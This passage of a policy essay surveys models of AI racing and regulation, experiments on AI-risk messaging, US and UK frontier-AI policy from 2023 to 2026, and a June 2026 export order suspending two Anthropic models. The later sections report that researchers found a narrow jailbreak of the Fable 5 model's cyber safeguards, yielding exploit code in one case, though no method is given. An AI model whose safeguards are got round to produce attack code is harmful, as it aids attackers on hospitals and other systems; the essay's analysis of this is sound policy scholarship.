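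The two companies need a regulator to make them richer because a private agreement to invest more would not hold. Once the developer had done its part, the specialist would do best to add its usual 0.25 and keep the savings. The developer can foresee this, so it doesn't invest more in the first place. A legal floor makes the agreement binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why companies openly call for regulation.

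The same arithmetic suggests a more self-interested reason, because the developer earns more from the strict rule that binds only its customer than from any other rule in the table. A developer that asks for "strong safety rules on how people use AI" may want a safer product, or it may want someone else to pay for the safety. In the second case it would be a bootlegger in Yandle's terms, but one with an unusually good argument for the rule, which does make the product safer.

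How far this applies to frontier AI depends on whether customers pay for safety. They probably do for medical software, since a hospital doesn't want to buy a product that misreads scans. They have much less reason to pay for an AI model that refuses to help an extortionist attack another hospital. If the market supplies no safety, a floor can't backfire by reducing it. The formal model is therefore a better guide to rules about faulty products than to rules about misuse, which many of the warnings concern. It also assumes that penalties are strict enough to make everyone comply.

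### When information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

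A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a number called enmity. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the risk of disaster when teams know nobody's capability (including their own), when each knows only its own, and when everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these results:

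| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, two teams that don't know either team's capability take full precautions. Either could improve its chance of winning by cutting safety a little, but the added risk of disaster would cancel the benefit. Once a team learns that it is weak, it has a reason to cut safety, and if both are weak, the winner will have done so. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. With enmity at 1, a leader whose lead is 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, because if it were more careful, the second team would have a reason to cut safety and overtake it.

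Less hostility always lowers the risk, and adding teams usually raises it. Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but full information isn't always the most dangerous. In the bottom row, where capability matters little and the teams are only moderately hostile, the risk is lower when they know about each other than when each knows only about itself.

This matters for warnings because they often reveal capabilities. A laboratory that tells the government its AI can write working attacks on hospital software also reveals to its rivals, if the news gets out, roughly how far ahead it is. The race could then become more dangerous even if the government did nothing. But the result covers only information about capability. Every team in the formal model already knows exactly how much danger each cut in safety creates, so it doesn't cover cases where teams learn that the technology is riskier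 than they thought, which is what most warnings try to tell people. The model therefore doesn't justify keeping quiet about danger, though it gives some reason for caution about publishing rankings of which laboratories are ahead.

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn that models firms dividing their resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence. In the model, each firm devotes a larger share to speed as more firms enter. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving carefully, its rivals slow down too, and everyone may be better off.

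In the same model, firms may keep racing after the expected value of winning has become negative. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A company could therefore believe its own warnings and still see no benefit in stopping alone, which is one answer to people who say it can't believe them if it keeps building the technology.

None of these models explains why a government picks one rule over another. Laufer and colleagues take the floors as given, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues has no government. The companies would respond the same way whether a legislature put a weak rule on specialists because it misunderstood the industry, because developers lobbied for it, or because a health ministry already had the power to regulate medical software.

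### Do warnings of extinction distract people from present harms?

Experiments can at least test how people respond to a warning. Critics often complain that extinction warnings draw attention away from existing harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If so, the warnings would unintentionally weaken support for policies that others propose to address those harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 from the United Kingdom and the rest from the United States. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New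 York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

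The effects on concern about immediate harms were inconsistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability (five-point scale) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after adjustment |
| Impact (ten-point scale) | −0.42, just short of significance after adjustment | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood (ten-point scale) | +0.36, not significant after adjustment | +0.07, not significant |

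Only the fall of 0.42 looks like evidence of distraction, and it didn't recur in the third experiment, which had more participants. Whichever headlines they had read, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. So the strong form of the complaint, that talk of extinction crowds out every other concern, looks wrong.

But the paper's title is stronger than its results, which show no consistent evidence of distraction after participants read five headlines once. The results also concern individuals' attention, and a person can worry about two things at once much more easily than a legislature can debate two bills at once. If extinction warnings displace other concerns, they may well do so in the competition for hearings and officials' time, which a survey of the public wouldn't detect. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some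 participants about AI governance policies and a petition for responsible AI, but their article reports only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

Campaigners worry instead that extinction warnings don't get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. They contend that messages about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health raise concern, and report support from a message test with 1,063 respondents. The paper's stated purpose is to mobilise the public, so its advice deserves more caution than findings from an independent test would.

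If the advice is right, it creates a problem for anyone who wants a particular policy. A campaigner who fears a loss of control over AI might win more support by talking about unemployment. But her new supporters could reasonably demand retraining schemes and limits on automation, which address unemployment rather than loss of control, and her request for independent testing of frontier models might get no further than before.

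### What gets a legislator's attention

Legislators' offices are closer to policy than the general public is, so an experiment on them is more useful than one on public opinion. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators, according to their account in The Living Library. Some emails contained a story about AI, some contained expert information, and a control version described the think tank. The emails also differed in whether they presented AI mainly as a matter of technological competition or as an ethical one. Schiff and Schiff counted how often recipients clicked a link to a fact sheet or story, or registered for or attended a webinar.

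Compared with the control version, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Stories were thus at least as effective as expertise, even on a technical subject. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) adds that stories helped under either framing of the issue. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more overall, though those with the least information probably need it most. Legislators in states without an AI law were also more likely to respond.

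This suggests that a vivid account of one hospital under attack may get as much attention from legislators' offices as a technical report. It doesn't suggest that legislators will support what the sender wants. The experiment involved no votes, and a click could come from a curious aide or an opponent looking for material. The percentages are relative increases, so they don't show how many offices paid attention. A vivid account could also trigger the availability heuristic described by Kuran and Sunstein, leading a legislator who remembers the hospital attack to draft a bill only about hospitals.

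The date also matters, because in late 2021 ChatGPT was still a year away and few legislators had reason to hold firm views on AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* examines whether AI policymaking in the United States, which looked bipartisan early on, will stay that way, using a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and four case studies of debates over laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. If the parties settle into opposing positions, the same email could attract one legislator and put off another, and an average effect from 2021 would not reliably predict how either would respond.

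Of the experiments, Schiff and Schiff's emails about technological competition come closest to testing the theory of securitization. But competition is only part of what politicians mean by a race with China, and the experiment measured clicks, which are not the most important outcome. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* gives examples of the national-security framing, including the claim that America can beat China only by out-innovating it, without European-style rules, and Vice President Vance's warning to European allies against partnering with authoritarian regimes. These remarks show that politicians use the framing. They don't show that it changed anyone's position, because a politician who already disliked regulation would also have reason to use it.

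A direct test would tell some people, chosen at random, that AI is a race with a hostile country and tell others that it endangers every country, then ask both groups about the same policies, including mandatory testing, a ban on foreign users, sharing safety research with rivals, and leaving companies unregulated. If the framing works as the theory suggests, the first group should be less willing to share research. The theory doesn't clearly predict whether that group would prefer the ban or no regulation, so those answers would be the most informative.

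## The record from 2023 to early 2026

The record of what people asked for on frontier AI, and what officials then signed, mostly begins in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release.

### The open letters and the order of October 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance.

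The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) followed three weeks later and gives governments seven recommendations that don't depend on a pause. It calls for mandatory audits and certification of powerful systems by accredited third parties before deployment, and for a risk assessment before anyone gets access to large amounts of computing power. Its other recommendations include national AI agencies with enforcement powers, strict liability for harm, and measures against model leaks. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning published that May, made no such recommendations.

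President Biden signed his executive order on 30 October. The order (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster could train a 10^26-operation model in about twelve days.

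| | What the Future of Life Institute asked for | What the order required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | The training of more powerful systems, and risks ranging from misinformation to loss of control | Information about such systems, including whether they could help with biological weapons or hacking, or copy themselves |
| Legal instrument | A moratorium if necessary, then compulsory audits, certification and liability | A reporting duty under the Defense Production Act |
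| Scope | Every laboratory going beyond GPT-4 | Companies above a threshold of computing power |
| Who decides | Outside auditors, before deployment | The company, which had to report but did not need permission |

The target matches fairly well, but the other three match badly. The choice of law explains much of this. The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president collect information about whether American industry can supply the national defence. The president could use it immediately, whereas a certification scheme would have needed legislation from Congress.

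The old law also affected the reasons officials gave. When Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, it said in the Federal Register (2024) that the government needed the information partly to determine "whether action is necessary to stimulate development" of these models. Eighteen months earlier, the pause letter had asked for slower development, and its organisers had wanted some of the same information. This rationale may have been little more than the wording a defence statute requires, because the questions to companies still covered weapons, software flaws and self-replication.

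The rule's scope was very narrow at first. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models. The rule was therefore mainly a way to monitor the next generation of models. Companies would have reported every quarter on their activities and their plans for the next six months, then answered detailed questions within 30 days.

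The letters came before the order, but it is unclear how much they contributed to it. The companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) reports that Biden grew more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue machine, according to his former deputy chief of staff. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, attributes the order to wider concerns such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs. Opponents attributed it to the people who warned about catastrophe. Bob Gourley, a former defence intelligence official quoted in The Washington Times (2025), wrote that "AI doomers" had worked hard to put the order in place, but he was celebrating its repeal and offered no evidence.

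The reporting on computing power is the part most likely to reflect those people's influence, since it follows from their view that risk grows with the scale of training. But the idea predates the letters. *Policymaking in the Pause* cites a detailed August 2022 proposal for government monitoring of computing power, which a British think tank drafted with several Anthropic employees. This is roughly what Kingdon's theory predicts, since specialists already had a draft when the alarm of 2023 made policymakers receptive to it.

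### What the government stopped receiving

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says Executive Order 14148 revoked it. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* instead attributes the revocation to an order of 23 January, which set out the new administration's AI policy.

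Much of what Biden had ordered was already finished, because agencies had written their reports and anyone could still use them. The continuing duties were what ended. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, both the submission of safety test results and the proposed rulemaking stopped that day. Companies no longer had to tell the government:

- what powerful models they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the training from attack;
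- who held the finished models' weights (the learned numbers that someone needs to run a copy) and how they guarded them against theft;
- how the models had performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what the company had done about the results;
- where the largest computing clusters were and how powerful they were.

It's unclear how much useful information the government lost as a result. The quarterly rule never took effect. Commerce had sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, but the answers were confidential, and the Inquirer reports that the public knows little about how the exchanges worked. The government also still had another source of information, because Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release. But these agreements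 were voluntary and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, did not cover every frontier company, so a developer could now choose to disclose nothing.

Just Security argues that the government had discarded tools designed to reveal the kind of risk that alarmed it in 2026. Their design supports this, since companies had to report tests of whether a model could find and exploit software flaws. It is unclear whether the reports would have reached the right officials in time.

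The people who wrote the letters certainly did not intend the repeal, but it was not necessarily a reaction to them. Trump had promised in his platform to revoke the order, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and Marc Andreessen had complained that such rules would hold America back while China advanced. However, the same document revoked dozens of Biden's orders on unrelated subjects. Trump was undoing his predecessor's work, and he could do it with a signature because Biden had used an executive order. Repealing a statute would have taken much longer, though passing one would also have been slower, and Congress might not have passed it at all.

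### The safety institutes change their names

Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute in the autumn of 2023. There is at least some evidence that the warnings reached the British government. The Future of Life Institute wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, before his AI summit that November and reminded him of the pause letter, which had called for agencies that could enforce rules. The new institutes could test models and publish research, but they depended on companies for access and could not block a release. Companies therefore still decided what to release, so the response differed from the letter's request long before the institutes were renamed.

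On 14 February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would have a new team working with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and closer ties with military scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud as examples of the risks the new name was meant to reflect.

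Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security from the start. This is hard to reconcile with the institute's founding goal in 2023, which was to explore all the risks, from social harms to the loss of human control. eWeek contrasts that goal with the new remit. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports objections from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology. The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group, objected to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, arguing that frontier models are themselves a security risk because of their cyber vulnerabilities.

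People who had warned about biological weapons or loss of control lost very little. In a written statement of 24 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government told MPs that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and called the institute critical to dealing with them. Later that year the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. But people who had warned about discriminatory software saw the government drop the subject from the remit of its main AI testing body.

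The American institute survived the repeal of Biden's order because it had a separate legal foundation, according to The Conference Board. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It remained the companies' contact for voluntary testing and still examined whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to evaluate foreign AI systems for hidden dangers and to resist foreign regulation that burdened American companies, neither of which safety campaigners had asked for. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which covered their performance, their security flaws and how often they repeated Communist Party narratives.

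The Congressional Research Service describes a general American shift from safety, such as building human values into AI, to security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. The American shift fits securitization theory better than the British case does. Both governments talked about security, but the British government promised to test models from any country, while the American government gave its testers a reason to care about a model's nationality. The renaming of the institutes does not look like a reaction to a new warning in either country. The warnings of 2023 help to explain why the institutes existed, and later politics explains what the two governments did with them.

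### A Manhattan Project for AI

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that superintelligence, far beyond human ability, might follow soon afterwards. He expected the US government to take charge through some kind of state project by 2027 or 2028, and he thought it should, because he did not believe start-ups could keep the technology from Chinese spies or be trusted to control it alone.

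Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a similar proposal. MeriTalk reports that the first of the commission's 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, which the commission defined as systems that match or surpass people at every mental task. The Pentagon would give the project national priority, and the government would sign multiyear contracts with private companies, as a commenter on *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) noted. The commission did not propose a specific amount of funding.

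The commission was not the first to compare AI with nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* had argued in 2023 that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should put the same effort into AI. The commission's example was instead one state building the weapon first, so the two bodies could want opposite things even if they agreed completely about how powerful AI would become.

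In March 2025 the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, replied to such proposals in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a crash programme would need data centres too large to hide, and that China would see it as a bid for permanent dominance and would sabotage it or start its own. They proposed deterrence instead, in which each country refrains from a sudden push for superintelligence because it knows that rivals can wreck the project. They also wanted to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists. They still supported competing with China, and favoured making AI chips in America and using AI in the armed forces.

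The recommendation was close to what Aschenbrenner had described, so he could not call it an unintended consequence of his warning. It shared his goal of an American lead, proposed a state programme, gave Washington a central role, and reached most of the industry through contracts, though he had put far more weight on secrecy. The pause letter's organisers could call it an unintended consequence of theirs, because they had asked for a public and verifiable halt that included all key actors, which is almost the reverse of a national race.

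There is less evidence that any of them caused the recommendation. The timing is consistent with Aschenbrenner's influence, but Congress had created the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of economic relations with China, and it would probably have recommended something about AI anyway. Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners and found a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China and little interest in regulation. Warnings that superintelligence was near may have changed the commission's goal from better chips and more engineers to a machine that could outthink people. Showing this would require internal drafts or correspondence from the commission.

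The recommendation was not binding, and Congress had not funded such a project by early 2026. In January 2025 Trump promoted Stargate, a private venture to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. In his November 2025 order on the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to use AI in scientific research, he did compare the programme to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. By then the phrase "Manhattan Project" was being used for something much less alarming than a state race to superintelligence.

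### SB 1047 and the effort to override state laws

With no federal statute expected soon, some of the people who had warned about catastrophe turned to California. Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The state's attorney general could have sued over catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the one-sentence statement, sought this specific law through its political arm, which was one of the bill's sponsors.

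Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting. The veto was a deliberate decision not to act, based mainly on the bill's scope. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53.

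Before the veto, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had all opposed the bill. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. But Anthropic concluded, after the bill was amended, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign fund that started with more than $100 million and opposed what it considered excessive state regulation.

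Federal politicians then tried to preempt state AI laws, or override them with federal law or policy. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of these laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In a December executive order, Trump set up a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from them. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes that order as an attempt to counter state regulation, and says the administration followed it in March 2026 by recommending that Congress adopt a unified federal approach.

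SB 1047 sought to prevent catastrophic harm through safety duties, whereas the December order sought to reduce the burden of differing state rules through lawsuits and grant conditions. The order was also broader, covering state AI laws on many subjects, with exceptions for some, such as child safety. Federal lawyers would choose which state laws to challenge, and judges would decide whether those laws stood.

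SB 1047 was the first prominent state bill aimed directly at frontier developers, and it gave them a strong reason to argue publicly for federal control. OpenAI made that argument in its letter responding to the bill, which establishes the link. This supports part of the claim that safety campaigners overreached and provoked Washington into overriding every state's rules.

But several contributing factors already existed. Before SB 1047, technology companies had spent years asking Congress to override state privacy laws. State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024 and more than a thousand in 2025, most of which did not concern catastrophic risk. The December order singles out Colorado's law for criticism. That law concerns discrimination by AI systems, and Colorado's governor signed it four months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Leading the Future copied a fund that the cryptocurrency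 industry had used in the 2024 elections. SB 1047 never became law, so federal law could not preempt it.

The federal government would therefore probably have tried to override state AI laws by 2025 even without SB 1047. The bill most likely led frontier companies to join the fight sooner and spend more on it. If so, some of the harm fell on people who had not sought that fight, such as the campaigners behind Colorado's AI discrimination law, who now had to defend it against the federal government.

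## The export order on two Anthropic models, June 2026

The Trump administration was trying to override state AI laws without any federal testing rules to replace them. Its executive order of 2 June 2026 partly filled the gap with a voluntary scheme that gave the government early access to new models for up to 30 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) links the shorter period to lobbying.

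Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme, so they had no agreed procedure when, ten days into that period, the government decided that a model already on sale was dangerous. The order's clause on compulsory licensing, as printed in the Federal Register, limits only the section that creates the scheme, so officials could still require licences under another law. A later clause preserves departments' existing powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

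Three days after the order, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of it is about getting advanced AI to the military and intelligence agencies faster and from more than one supplier. It also directs officials to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year.

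The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but the company had a dispute with the Pentagon a few months earlier. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government responded by putting it on a national security blacklist. Anthropic was still challenging the blacklisting in court in June 2026.

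### Fable 5 and Amodei's essay

Anthropic had warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and held it back from wide release. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version of the newer Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat those safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. The think tank CEPA reports that the US and British governments reviewed the model before release. Dawn cites a person close to the company who said the US government had approved the launch.

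At the launch, Anthropic said that people would probably find jailbreaks despite the safeguards. It planned to keep most of them narrow, make universal ones very hard to develop, and watch for attackers and cut them off quickly. To help with this monitoring, it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days, even though the policy hurt its relations with customers. A narrow jailbreak three days after release was therefore something Anthropic expected, but an official who had taken the safeguards as a promise that Fable 5 couldn't do what the jailbreak made it do would see a product failure.

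Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* the next day. He asked for mandatory third-party testing in four risk areas, a limited power to block releases, security standards to protect model weights, and prompt reports of serious incidents. He compared the system he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration, and he wanted officials to be able to recall models that had already been released. He also asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which democracies would share among themselves and deny to adversaries. Two days later, the Commerce Department combined recalls and export controls in a way he hadn't proposed.

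### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Amodei that the company needed a licence to export or transfer Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those working in the United States, and would last until further notice. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

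In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as any organisation incorporated abroad. A Canadian software engineer in Chicago on a temporary visa counts, but her internet address wouldn't distinguish her from an American colleague. If the two share an office account, Anthropic can't tell which of them typed a question. Collecting proof of citizenship from customers would have taken time, and the order applied at once. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

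The letter didn't prohibit Americans in the United States from using the models, and it set out how Anthropic could apply for a licence. Anthropic chose to comply by shutting the models down worldwide, though it is hard to see what else the company could safely have done that evening.

### What the two sides believed had happened

Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House. CEPA says the models were offline within a day of the complaint. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power. These ties made Amazon an awkward source for the government to rely on, but they also gave it reasons to avoid damaging Anthropic, so they don't clearly make its report less credible.

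The Commerce Department declined to comment at first. The fullest early account of the government's case came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account as saying that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks said that the jailbreak gave users something like a working cyber weapon and that the export order was a reluctant last resort. The administration also complained that Anthropic hadn't taken the warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

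According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. An export order fits this concern much better than it fits a jailbreak, because it restricts who has the model. But this concern doesn't explain why the order covered Fable 5, which anyone could use, or why it covered every country.

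Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no company could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

After the government lifted the order, Anthropic said that Fable 5 had in one case produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, according to Reuters (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman). This account was somewhat worse for the company than its statement of 12 June, which had mentioned only the discovery of flaws. One such case falls well short of proving that the model was a cyber weapon, particularly if rival models could have written the same code.

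An independent tester could have settled much of this by trying the same requests on Fable 5 and its competitors. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same ability, which tests the department had relied on, whether it had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order, and who would decide when access could return.

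If Sacks was right about the earlier request, the shutdown looks less like an accident. In that case, the government wanted Anthropic to repair or withdraw Fable 5, had no law that clearly let it order a withdrawal, and used an export rule about foreigners to take the model offline for Americans too. If he was wrong, officials may not have realised that Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality.

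### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department had used is-informed letters fairly regularly before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department typically sent them to makers of chips or chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule. The letter to Anthropic concerned a product that export controls hadn't previously covered, and it applied to every foreign customer.

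Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown describes. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The House members asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice before using the first, as they understood the act to require.

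Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation they used concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, which makes it a strange basis for stopping civilian users elsewhere, such as a hospital in Toronto, from using the models. The firm calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds, regardless of the user's country or purpose, unprecedented.

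Even with a valid reason for control, the department can require an export licence only for an export. When a person in Paris uses Fable 5, she sends a question over the internet and receives an answer. The model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls or rents, and she never receives them or the source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that this kind of remote access to cloud software isn't an export, provided that the supplier doesn't transfer the underlying technology or source code. Companies had based their plans on these opinions for years, and the department still had them on its website when it wrote to Anthropic.

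A 2016 rule supported the same conclusion. The Harvard Law Review explains that, under this rule, potential access to a technology doesn't by itself count as receiving it, because the technology stays hidden. Also under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form isn't a deemed export, even though a determined engineer might be able to reconstruct the source code from it. Using a model over the internet reveals even less of the underlying technology than such a program does.

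In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely. Its supporters evidently thought the department lacked that power. The bill isn't conclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency may already have, but together with the three opinions it made the department's position hard to defend.

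The government could have made two fairly good arguments. First, remote access may eventually transfer much of what a model can do, because a foreign company can ask it a vast number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic had accused Chinese laboratories of this practice, called distillation. Second, the regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable 5's output gave a foreign user instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, that output might be an export, whatever the status of the model.

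Rozenshtein considers that second argument plausible, but it covers only dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop such answers, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick didn't make the argument, since his letter restricted the models themselves rather than particular outputs.

The law fits best for employees with direct access to the weights, because giving weights to a foreign engineer looks much more like exporting a technology. But Rozenshtein points out that banning that access could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness that worried the government.

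Commerce could have used its export powers more even-handedly. Mayer Brown suggests that it could identify the technical capabilities that cause concern, then publish a control in a holding category for items not yet on the permanent list. Every developer would know the threshold, and the same rule would cover a rival's equally capable model, though it would still restrict only foreigners' access.

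### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and daily talks followed. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in a federal court in Washington. Legion had built its platform around Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute.

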